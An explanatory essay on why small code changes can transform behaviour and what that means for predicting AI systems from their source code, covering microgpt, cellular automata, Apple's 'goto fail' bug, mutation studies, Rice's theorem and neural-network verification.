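# Why small code differences can produce large behavioural differences, and what this means for predicting AI behaviour from source code

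## What counts as the source code of an AI system?

Computer programs, living organisms and trained AI models each have a compact description from which their behaviour follows: the program's text, the genome, or the code and data behind the model. Most tiny changes to that description do little or nothing, but some transform the behaviour. This matters for predicting what an AI system will do, because reading its source code seems the obvious way to predict it. How well that could work depends first on what "source code" means, which is less clear for an AI system than for an ordinary program.

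Source code ordinarily means the text of a program as people write it. A programmer writes instructions in a language such as Python or C++, and another program translates them into operations that the machine carries out. The program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs or does across all the inputs it may receive, results from what the programmer wrote. If a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, the mistake is in a line of its code or in a table that the code refers to.

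Most current AI systems rest instead on a neural network, a long calculation built from simple steps. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies these by other numbers, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats. A single unit might compute max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where the x's come from the input and the w's are the network's weights, also known as parameters. The weights determine what the network does, but programmers don't choose them. Large language models, the networks that produce text, can have billions or trillions of weights, and as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers don't know how to pick good values in advance. They start with random values and let an automatic procedure called training adjust them.

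The whole procedure takes very little code. In February 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and then runs a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. In *microgpt*, Karpathy writes that the file contains the full algorithm, and that commercial systems add scale and a great deal of engineering without changing the core. His example trains a network with 4,192 weights on a list of about 32,000 first names. After about a minute of training on a laptop, the program prints invented names such as "karia" and "vialan".

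Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. In microgpt, the network reads a name letter by letter and, at each position, assigns a probability to each of 27 possible continuations, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the end of the name. If it gives the correct continuation probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, so a perfect prediction has loss 0. Blind guessing among the 27 options gives a loss of −log(1/27), about 3.3, which is roughly where microgpt starts. Because names are hard to guess, the loss is still around 2.37 after 1,000 steps, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a typical probability of one in eleven.

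Gradient descent reduces the loss. For every weight, the program calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Karpathy illustrates gradients with a toy loss L = ab + a, where a = 2 and b = 3, so L = 8. The gradient is 4 for a and 2 for b. With a step size of 0.01, a falls by 0.04 and b by 0.02, and L drops to about 7.80. Microgpt does the same for its 4,192 weights, using one name per step and a refinement that also takes recent gradients into account.

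Training also depends on chance, because the starting weights are random and the program shuffles the names. A computer generates these random numbers by a fixed rule from one starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Karpathy's *microgpt* file sets the seed to 42 near the top. Training runs for 1,000 steps, with one name per step, so it uses only about 3% of the 32,033 names in the list, and the seed determines which ones.

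### From code to behaviour

Two formulas summarise the chain. The training code, the data and the seed go into training, and weights W come out. The weights and an input then go into the running code, and an output results:

```
W = Train(code, data, seed)
output = Run(W, input)
```

The model's behaviour is the whole relation between input and output in the second line. The first line yields a list of numbers and does not describe behaviour. Karpathy mentions some regularities that training on names picks up, such as that names often start with a consonant and that "q" and "u" tend to go together. Neither fact appears in the 200 lines. To find them from the first formula, a reader would have to study the names, or carry out the training and examine what the resulting weights do.

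The behaviour still depends on the code. Substituting one formula into the other gives output = Run(Train(code, data, seed), input), so on a given machine these ingredients completely determine the output. Run also makes random draws, because the network supplies probabilities and the program picks letters according to them, but in microgpt the same seed governs those draws. A description can therefore determine a behaviour without showing a reader what that behaviour is, and much confusion about AI source code comes from overlooking this difference.

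The gap is most visible in the data. Karpathy notes that the program will learn to generate city names, English words or short poems if given a file of them, with no change to the rest of the code. The user need not even edit the code, because the program downloads the list of first names only if it finds no file named "input.txt" on the computer. If such a file already exists, the program trains on that, and identical source code yields a different model. The number of weights can also change, because the program builds its alphabet from the characters in the data, and each additional character adds 32 weights. Somebody with only the 200 lines can conclude that the finished model will imitate some collection of short texts, but cannot tell which.

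Commercial models go through further stages, which the same two formulas cover. After its first round of training, a model only continues documents. Engineers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or with a new reward. In the simplest version, they replace the original documents with curated conversations, and Karpathy says the algorithm stays the same. In another version, reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, people or programs give each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Fine-tuning is therefore another application of Train, starting from existing weights instead of random ones.

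A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the company running the model places before the user's words. It does not change the weights, and it enters the second formula as part of the input. A company can therefore change how its product behaves by retraining the model on new data or by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and someone who inspected only the training code would see neither change.

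### Four meanings of "source code"

The narrowest candidate is the training script, which carries out Train. Another is the running code, which carries out Run. Microgpt keeps both in one file, but in a commercial product the running code alone can be very large. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a programming tool built on its Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, counted around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leaked code was the "harness", the software that connects the model to other tools and supplies instructions and guardrails, and did not include the model's weights.

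Readers of the leaked files could learn a good deal about the behaviour that programmers had written by hand, as they could from the source code of any program. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the code contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not yet released, including a background mode in which the tool keeps working while its user is idle. Readers could not learn how the model would reply to a given request, because that depends on weights that the files did not include. The leaked code was some 2,500 times as long as microgpt, yet nobody could obtain a working language model from it alone.

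The weights determine a model's outputs, given the running code and an input, so they could be called its real source code. But nobody wrote them, and they are not much like a text that someone can read. Researchers can print out every weight of a model and record the activity of every internal component as it processes a prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are of little use for predicting responses to new prompts. Researchers have identified some circuits, which are parts of a network whose computation they can tie to a particular behaviour, such as simple arithmetic or retrieving a word from earlier in a text, but they have no such account of most of what a large model does.

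Karpathy's influential 2017 essay *Software 2.0* proposes another division. It treats the dataset and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation before training fills in the weights, as the source code of a neural network. Training corresponds to the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and the trained network corresponds to the compiled program. The essay is not entirely consistent, since it also describes the new kind of software as "written in" weights. The proposal fits the way engineers work, because when a network fails on rare cases, they usually add examples of those cases to the data and leave the code as it is.

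However, the comparison with a compiler makes AI behaviour seem more predictable than it is. A compiler has to preserve what the source code prescribes for every input, whereas a dataset prescribes answers only for its own examples, and training determines the rest in ways the dataset does not specify. Many different sets of weights can fit the same examples about equally well but disagree on other inputs, especially out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. The comparison also has no obvious place for the seed.

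In the broadest sense, an AI system's source code is everything that determines its behaviour: training code, running code, weights, system prompt, hardware, and the current contents of its memory. People discussing AI safety tend to assume something like this sense when they imagine AI systems that inspect one another's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Source code in this sense determines behaviour by definition, apart from the effect of future inputs. But an inspector wants the source code in order to understand it, and the definition doesn't establish that they could.

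The term "source code" is clearest when it refers only to the code people write to train a model and to run the finished model. The dataset belongs to the training recipe, which is everything chosen before training: code, data, the order of the data, settings and reward. A training run is one execution of a recipe, with one seed on particular hardware. Separating these terms avoids suggesting that the same code always produces the same model.

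### Sensitivity and opacity

When people call a system unpredictable, they can easily confuse two properties, sensitivity and opacity. Sensitivity is how much the behaviour changes for a given small change in code, recipe or weights. Opacity is how hard it is to work out the behaviour from a description of the system. Two one-line functions show that a system can have one without the other.

```
def f(x): return +(x*x + 1)
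def g(x): return sha256("hello" + x)
```

Changing the plus sign at the start of f's formula to a minus sign changes every output, since x² + 1 is never zero. For x = 5, the function used to return 26 and now returns −26. If we measure sensitivity simply as the share of inputs on which the old and new versions disagree, this edit scores 100%. But f is not at all opaque, because anyone who knows the old function immediately knows the new one.

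The function g uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash that turns any text into a number of 256 binary digits. When x is empty, changing the "h" in "hello" to a capital changes the start of the output from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3 (in base 16). The outputs for other values of x change just as thoroughly. On average about half of the binary digits flip, and nobody knows a quicker way to tell which ones than running the procedure. The lack of a shortcut makes g opaque even though the text of SHA-256 is short and public, and SHA-256 was designed to have this property.

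A system can also be opaque without being very sensitive. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switched off parts of a language model, they sometimes found that other parts changed their activity and took over the missing function. Such a model tolerates damage but is still very hard to read. Some edits are guaranteed to leave a network's behaviour unchanged. For example, one layer of microgpt has 64 interchangeable units. Swapping any two of them, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same, apart from rounding. A large difference between two sets of weights therefore doesn't prove that they produce different behaviour.

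Whether one can predict how a code change will affect a trained model also depends on how finely one describes the behaviour. If someone replaces microgpt's list of first names with a list of cities, practically every output will change. It is obvious beforehand that the model will invent cities, but not which ones. If they instead change the seed from 42 to 43, the particular names will almost certainly be different, and looking at the new seed won't reveal them, but they will very probably still look like names.

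We can ask two questions about any small difference in code, recipe or weights. The first is how much it changes behaviour, and on which inputs. The second is whether someone could have predicted that change, at the level of detail they cared about, without running the system.

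## Why can one changed character transform what a program does?

In his 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that changing a single bit of a program (one binary digit, 0 or 1) "can have the most drastic consequences". He contrasted this with pressing a pencil slightly harder, which makes the line slightly thicker, and with a violinist slightly misplacing a finger, which makes the note slightly out of tune.

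Passing a few tests doesn't show that a program will work on other inputs. Dijkstra observed that we test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range and assume that it will work for those in between, but that assumption is unsafe for a program. A program that correctly sorts lists of 10 and 1,000 items may still fail on a list of 256, because its author may have written code that applies only to lists of that length. Dijkstra also made the stronger claim that there is no meaningful measure under which small changes to a program have small effects, and that there never will be.

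### How a small edit grows

Part of the explanation is that programs make choices. At a branch, the program tests a condition and carries out different instructions depending on the answer:

```
if balance >= 0: approve()
else:            refuse()
```

Deleting the "=" changes the decision only for accounts with a balance of exactly zero, while replacing the ">" with "<" reverses it for every other account. If balances are whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, the first one-character edit changes one outcome out of 2,001 and the second changes 2,000.

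An edit can also spread through shared state, meaning stored values that many parts of a program use. Suppose a payroll program keeps the tax rate in one place. Changing it from 0.20 to 0.02 alters every payslip and the annual accounts, so the error may appear far from the edit, in the output of code that nobody has touched.

Repetition can multiply the effect of a small change. A loop runs the same instructions many times, including any mistake in them, and often each round starts from the result of the previous one. If each round doubles a number, a starting value that is off by 1 gives a result that is off by 1,024 after ten rounds. This feedback can also shrink an error. If each round instead halves the number and adds 1, the same initial error falls to 1/1,024 after ten rounds, and the result approaches 2 whatever the starting value.

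### A worked example: Rule 110 and Rule 108

An elementary cellular automaton combines all of these mechanisms in a program small enough to run by hand. It is a row of cells, each 1 (live) or 0 (dead). At every step, each cell's new value depends on the current values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table of eight outputs specifies the whole program. Reading the outputs as a binary number gives the rule its name, so 01101110 is Rule 110. Changing the output for the pattern 001 from 1 to 0 gives 01101100, which is Rule 108.

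```
pattern     111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
Rule 110     0    1    1    0    1    1    1    0
Rule 108     0    1    1    0    1    1    0    0
```

Start with one live cell in an endless row of dead ones. The live cell has dead neighbours on both sides, so its pattern is 010, and under both rules it stays alive. The cell to its right has the pattern 100 and stays dead under both. The cell to its left has the pattern 001. Under Rule 108 this cell also stays dead, so the row is exactly as it was, and since the next step begins from the same row, nothing will ever change. Under Rule 110 the cell on the left comes alive. There are now two live cells, which create patterns that did not occur before, such as 011 and 110, and the row develops as follows:

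```
          Rule 110    Rule 108
start            1           1
step 1          11           1
step 2         111           1
step 3        1101           1
step 4       11111           1
step 5      110001           1
```

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is also capable of universal computation, meaning that it can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can if the starting row suitably encodes the program and its data. A single cell is not such a row, but after five steps the pattern it produces is already clearly different from Rule 108's motionless cell.

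On a row of randomly chosen cells, about one position in eight has the pattern 001, so after one step the two rules disagree on only about an eighth of the cells. The larger difference comes from repeating the step, with each new row used as the input for the next. It also depends on the starting row. If every cell starts dead, the pattern 001 never occurs and the two rules always agree.

Other edits of the same size to Rule 110 have different results. Changing the output for 111 from 0 to 1 gives Rule 238, under which a lone cell grows into a solid block that gets one cell longer at each step. Changing the output for 010 from 1 to 0 gives Rule 106, under which a lone cell only moves one place to the left at each step.

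### A duplicated line in Apple's software

In February 2014 Apple issued an urgent correction to the code with which its devices checked that a secure website was genuine. The fault was one repeated line:

```
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
    goto fail;
```

The code performs a series of checks and stores each result in `err`, where 0 means no error. The instruction `goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which cleans up and returns `err`. In the C language, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement, so the first `goto fail` runs only when the check finds an error. The second is outside the `if`, despite its indentation, and runs whenever the check succeeds, when `err` is still 0. The function then skips the remaining steps, including verifying the website's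 digital signature, and returns 0, which the rest of the software treats as a valid signature.

An attacker who controlled somebody's network connection could therefore impersonate a secure site. The software still worked as before with genuine sites, whose signatures would have passed anyway, so a test that used only genuine sites would have missed the problem. The edit affected only a tiny share of everyday connections. If the programmers had put braces around both copies of the line, the second would have been harmless, because the program would always have jumped away before reaching it.

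### Changing programs at random

Cases like this one become famous because they are disastrous, so we can't use them to estimate how often small changes cause disasters. To find that out, researchers have damaged programs on purpose. The Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which Rinard, Cadar and Nguyen altered the stopping condition of 326 loops in the email program Pine, replacing "<" with "<=" and ">" with ">=". The altered program had obvious anomalies, but the researchers could still use it to send and receive email.

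In a later, more systematic study, *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs totalling more than 150,000 lines of code. Each edit copied a statement to another place, deleted a statement, or swapped two. They edited both C source code and the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from it. They called an edit neutral, a term from biology, if the altered program still compiled and passed all its tests. To avoid overstating the programs' robustness, they edited only code that the tests ran, and they counted variants as one if they compiled to identical instructions.

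On average, 36.8% of the variants were neutral, with individual programs ranging from 21.2% to 90.4%. The highest figure came from the low-level code of an image library with only ten tests, which exercised about 15% of its statements, so it probably reflects the limited tests more than the program. Apple's repeated line, which is a copied statement, would likewise have counted as neutral if the tests had used only honest websites.

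Schulte and colleagues addressed this objection by including four simple sorting programs whose tests exercised every statement and every low-level instruction. An average of 26.7% of edits to these programs were still neutral. They also examined 35 neutral variants of one of the programs by hand and judged them all to be valid ways of sorting. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces or line breaks of their output, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did redundant work. Whether the first twelve changed the program's behaviour depends on whether spacing counts as part of that behaviour. The share of edits that leave a program behaving exactly the same is smaller. Schulte and colleagues found figures of 6% to 10% in earlier studies, which used different kinds of edits.

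They also planted five bugs that the existing tests could not detect in each of 11 programs, and generated 5,000 "neutral" variants of each program. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix a planted bug. These changes were beneficial, but they show that an edit can pass every available test and still change what the program does on other inputs.

### Disturbing a program while it runs

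Danglot, Preux and colleagues tested Dijkstra's claim in *Correctness Attraction* (2016). They left the code unchanged and altered one value during each run, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching true and false. They used ten Java programs, of 42 to 568 lines, for which they could check completely whether the output was right. For their chosen inputs, they did a separate run for each time a program computed such a value. Of the 2,917,701 runs, 67.76% still gave a correct output.

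That figure is not comparable with the 36.8% for edited programs. An edit takes effect every time the program reaches it. Danglot and colleagues disturbed each run only once, so their experiment measures how well a computation recovers from a single disturbance.

Recovery depended on the type of error and the program. Averaged over the ten programs, adding 1 left 66% of runs correct, but reversing a true or false left only 37% correct, because it often sends the program down a different branch. In a program that finds edges in images, adding 1 left 94% of runs correct, because later steps average neighbouring values and so smooth out an error in one of them. In MD5, a hash function of the same general kind as SHA-256, adding 1 left 29% correct.

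The differences within a single program were equally large. One of the ten programs was quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item as a "pivot", separating smaller items from larger ones, and repeating this on each group. Danglot and colleagues disturbed 41 expressions in it. Adding 1 never spoiled the result at 19 of them and always spoiled it at three. The expression that selects the pivot was among the 19, because quicksort works with any pivot, although some make it slower.

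Sometimes the direction of a change matters more than its size. In a program that compares two sequences, adding 1 to either dimension of a table reserved memory that the program never used, so the output was always correct. Subtracting 1 made the table too small, and the output was never correct.

A disturbance while a program runs can change its answer for only a few inputs. One short loop counts down to 1 from a starting number, drops the last two binary digits of each number, and combines the digits that remain. In 4,950 runs with one disturbance each, Danglot and colleagues got five wrong answers, for the starting numbers 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, which are each one less than a power of two. Adding 1 to 7, which is 111 in binary, gives 1000, which uses a digit position that no other number in the countdown uses. Someone who tested only starting numbers from 32 to 62 would have concluded that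 the loop was immune to these disturbances.

Danglot and colleagues warn that their percentages may be too high, because some disturbances were harmless only for the inputs they tried. Skipping some iterations of one loop in MD5 still gave the correct hash for texts of 100 characters, but gave the wrong hash for a text of 10,000 characters.

### Why disturbances fade

Many of these cases occur because computing usually discards information. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) gives addition as an example. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 make 8, so nobody can tell from the result which pair was added. An error that changes one pair into the other disappears once the numbers are added. Multiplication by zero erases any error in the other number. The more operations a value passes through before the output, the more opportunities there are for an error in it to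 vanish.

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, tested this on ten programs that he had bred by random variation and selection to produce the Fibonacci sequence. Each program was a large formula of nested functions. He replaced the value at every point in every formula with a random number, one point at a time, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same. The chance that a change would reach the output fell exponentially with the number of functions, d, between the two, roughly as e^(−d/3) to e^(−d/5). At those rates, the chance falls a hundredfold over 14 to 23 levels of nesting.

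The size of the disturbance hardly mattered. Langdon repeated the experiment, adding 1 to a value instead of replacing it with a random number that could run into the billions. In six of the ten programs, the share of places where a disturbance affected the output was exactly the same, and in the others it was close.

The 99.7% figure does not apply to ordinary software. Langdon let the programs evolve for 1,000 generations with no size limit, and they accumulated a lot of code that contributed little. In the smallest program, with 771 elements, 7.5% of the places could affect the output, compared with 0.03% in the most robust.

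The evidence is less dramatic for software that people wrote. Langdon's *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* reports random edits to an image-processing program in C, and more than 53% of the edited versions compiled and gave identical output. Fading explains only part of this, because he puts the overall rate of disturbances that began and then died out at about 10%. Many of the other edits presumably never disturbed anything. Depth also had a clear effect in this program. Excluding errors that the program itself detected, almost no disturbance that began more than 30 nested functions deep reached the output.

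Fading absorbs mistakes, but it also hides them. Langdon (2024) argues that this makes deeply nested software hard to test and debug, and helps explain why companies prefer to test small modules separately. A fault deep inside a large program may have no visible effect in thousands of runs, until the program receives an input for which the effect does not fade.

### How to measure a change

These experiments refute the common belief that almost any disturbance will break software. They don't refute Dijkstra's statement that a tiny change can be drastic, and quicksort has three places where adding 1 always ruins the result. Many random edits have no visible effect, some have an effect only on rare inputs, and a few have drastic effects, so the average effect is a poor guide to what any particular edit will do.

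Dijkstra's stronger claim, that there is no measure of size by which small changes always have small effects, holds up better, at least for the obvious measures. Renaming a variable throughout a program can alter thousands of characters without changing its behaviour, while Apple's extra line changed behaviour with only ten. Depth is more informative than length, but it indicates only how likely an edit is to have a large effect. To know what a particular edit will do, someone has to work out which inputs reach it and what the later code does with the result, and Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for every program.

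## Can a program's behaviour be worked out from its code without running it?

The behaviour of many programs can be worked out from their code without running them. For example, anyone who reads the earlier function f, which returns x² + 1, can see that it never returns a negative number. But in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for almost any question about behaviour, no single method can give the correct answer for every program. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

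Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it ever outputs anything. Returning the square of the input is a semantic property, but containing an `if` statement is not, and a simple text search can check for it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Undecidable means that no program can take any other program as input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether it has the property.

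### A sketch of the proof

The proof builds on an older result. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program a and input i, whether a will eventually stop on i or run forever. Suppose that somebody nevertheless had a perfect detector of squaring programs. They could then write this:

```
def t(n):
    a(i)            # first run some other program
    return n*n      # only then show the property
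```

If a stops on input i, t goes on to its second line and squares n. If a runs forever, t never returns anything. So t is a squaring program exactly when a stops, and running the detector on t would tell us whether a stops. Turing proved that no program can always determine this, so the detector cannot exist.

The same argument applies to behaviours other than squaring, and it also rules out a perfect detector of programs that never delete a file. With a deletion in its second line, t is safe exactly when a runs forever.

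*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct version for AI. Suppose a verifier could determine whether any given model produces only acceptable outputs. Someone could then write a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. If the copy classifies the model as acceptable, the model produces an unacceptable output; otherwise, it produces only acceptable ones. Either way, the verifier is wrong about this model.

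Whether two programs behave identically is also undecidable, so no general method can always tell whether an edit has changed a program's behaviour. Schulte and colleagues had to classify their random edits using tests, which can miss a change.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that this does not rule out settling the question for a particular program, which people do all the time.

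It also permits a method that sometimes declines to answer. A checker can reply "safe" or "don't know", provided that it never says "safe" wrongly. Many compilers work like this. In a language that forbids adding a number to a piece of text, the compiler will reject the following line even though no whole number x has a negative square, so the faulty addition would never happen:

```
if x*x < 0: return "five" + 1
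```

Programmers who use such a language lose a few harmless programs and in return never meet this kind of error.

Finally, programmers can write a program with a proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they designed seL4 to make a proof feasible in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, first finished the proof in 2009. According to the group's *Proof Statistics*, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The proof, written by people and checked by a computer, covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified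 code.

The proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes and nothing else, for every input. No test suite, however large, can show this. Such a proof would expose a fault like Apple's duplicated line, because the check would fail after any edit that made the kernel depart from its specification.

The guarantee depends on the specification, though. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The guarantee also depends on assumptions about everything outside the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these, including that the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct and that the hardware works as its makers describe. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover leaks through timing. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

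### Does it apply to neural networks?

A single pass through a neural network is a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always halts. If the input has a maximum length of L bits, there are at most 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, run the network on every input and check the outputs. The behaviour of one pass is therefore decidable, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

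Checking a language model's behaviour on every possible input is not practical. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes exactly 100 of them as input. The number of possible inputs is 50,000^100, or about 10^470. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs per second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10^36 by now. Current models can take far more than 100 tokens.

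Checking every output also requires a program that can test whether it is acceptable. Such a checker is easy to write for a squaring program, but nobody knows how to write one that detects every harmful answer. If such a checker existed, Melo and colleagues suggest, engineers could attach it to the model and replace each output that failed with a fixed, approved one. The combined system's outputs would then always pass the check, without anyone having to predict the model's behaviour.

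#### Checking many inputs at once

A neural network verifier is designed to check many inputs at once instead of going through them one at a time. Each unit that computes max(0, s) outputs either its sum s or 0. Once we fix which of the two happens at every unit, the network reduces to linear formulas, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input that fits this case violates a given property. But a network with n such units has up to 2^n cases, so 300 units can give about 2 × 10^90.

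Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of test networks built from a classic NP-complete problem. Their designer took random logic puzzles, in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that a long formula comes out true, and turned each into a small network. Some input violates the network's specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

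NP-completeness is about the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check. Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and chose one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". The system's developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a fault in an encounter they had not simulated.

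Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and slow, took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the method ran out of time on four more. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table that the network was meant to replace. For every property, the method had to fix far fewer than 300 units one after another, so it could rule out large groups of cases without examining each case individually.

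They also asked how far one could alter an input before the advice changed. Around one of their five test points, the advice stayed the same as long as no input value moved by more than 0.025, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it. A proof of this kind puts an exact limit on sensitivity near a single input. To extend it to all inputs, they had to analyse two copies of the network side by side, which worked only for small networks.

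#### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Checking each of the aircraft properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, while the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe allowed 116 seconds for each. The winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

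The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Its problems concerned small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. Other networks had nearly 70 million weights but only two or five inputs. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are harder. The competition's two dedicated transformer examples classified small images and got about 60% of them right. One had two layers and the other three, and each had fewer than 80,000 weights. Their designers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The question was whether an image's label would stay the same if every pixel value changed by at most 1/255.

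One set of problems did involve text, including whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 weights then sorted these lists into two classes. The tools verified only the small network, so the proofs do not cover the language model.

Even these results can depend on the hardware, because computers round their calculations. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, and they published a second set of scores that tolerated an error of one millionth.

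Verification therefore works when somebody can state the property precisely and the range of inputs is narrow. A general claim such as "this model never deceives its user" meets neither condition. A large language model also has many thousands of times more weights than the transformers in the competition.

### Models that run in a loop

One pass through a language model produces only the probabilities for the next token. To write a whole reply, the code that runs the network draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Nothing in the network guarantees that this will happen, so the code also sets a maximum number of steps, as Melo and colleagues note.

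An AI agent adds a further loop. The model can call a tool, such as a web search or a program it has just written, and the running code carries out the call and returns the result to the model. The agent may also store notes for later use. Suppose a user tells an agent to run program a and email a colleague when it finishes. If the agent follows the instruction, whether it sends the email depends on whether a halts. Rice's proof uses the same construction. Checking each pass through the loop separately would not show whether the email will be sent.

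Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but every real computer has a limited amount. With M bits of memory, a machine that receives no new input has at most 2^M states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. However, even a million bits, a tiny amount by modern standards, allow 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to build in a much tighter limit, such as a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour decidable again, though deciding it may still take a lot of computation.

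Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such limits help only with one fixed system. Even then, checking the system can be PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. An agent that rewrites its own code becomes a different system each time. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting step and shows that no algorithm can tell, for every currently safe system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification.

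The preprint concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certified safety, and therefore that general intelligence and verified safety conflict. The proof does not support so strong a conclusion. Like Rice's theorem, it shows that no single method works for all systems, but it does not rule out a particular agent built to accept only modifications that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. That may be right, but the size of the sacrifice is an engineering question that the theorem does not settle.

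### When there is no shortcut

Even when a question is certain to be answered after a known number of steps, there may be no quicker way to find the answer than to carry out those steps. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps requires running it for a million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computation. Rule 238 from the previous section is reducible when it starts from a lone cell. The block grows by one cell at each step, so its length after a million steps can be calculated without simulation as 1,000,001 cells.

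Wolfram proposed, based on computer experiments, that most cellular automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this explains why complex systems are hard to model. If he is right, reading the rules of such a system cannot replace running it.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied that this assumes we want to know every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for "coarse-grained" versions of automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards information. They then looked for a simpler rule B that would predict the symbols without reference to the original cells. For a rule A, the requirement is that these two procedures always give the same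 result:

```
run A for N × t steps, then replace the blocks with symbols
replace the blocks with symbols, then run B for t steps
```

Rule 146, a cellular automaton, produces patterns that look random. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and each block is marked 1 when all three cells are live and 0 otherwise, the marks taken every three steps follow Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell is live only if it and both its neighbours were live one step before.

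```
pattern     111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
Rule 146     1    0    0    1    0    0    1    0
Rule 128     1    0    0    0    0    0    0    0
```

One can check this by hand. Under Rule 146, three live cells in a row can arise only if the five cells above them were all live. Any other combination leaves at least one of the three dead. For instance, if the first of the three came from the pattern 100, the second must have come from 001, and the third must then have come from 010 or 011, both of which give 0. A full block of three therefore requires nine live cells in a row three steps earlier, made up of the block itself and its two neighbours. This is what Rule 128 prescribes for blocks.

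If a row contains a stretch of exactly 300 live cells that fills 100 blocks, the stretch loses one block at each end every three steps and has no full block left after 150 steps. Someone can predict this from Rule 128 without working out any of the seemingly random detail around the stretch. But Rule 128 gives no information about that detail, so it doesn't help predict whether a particular cell there will be live.

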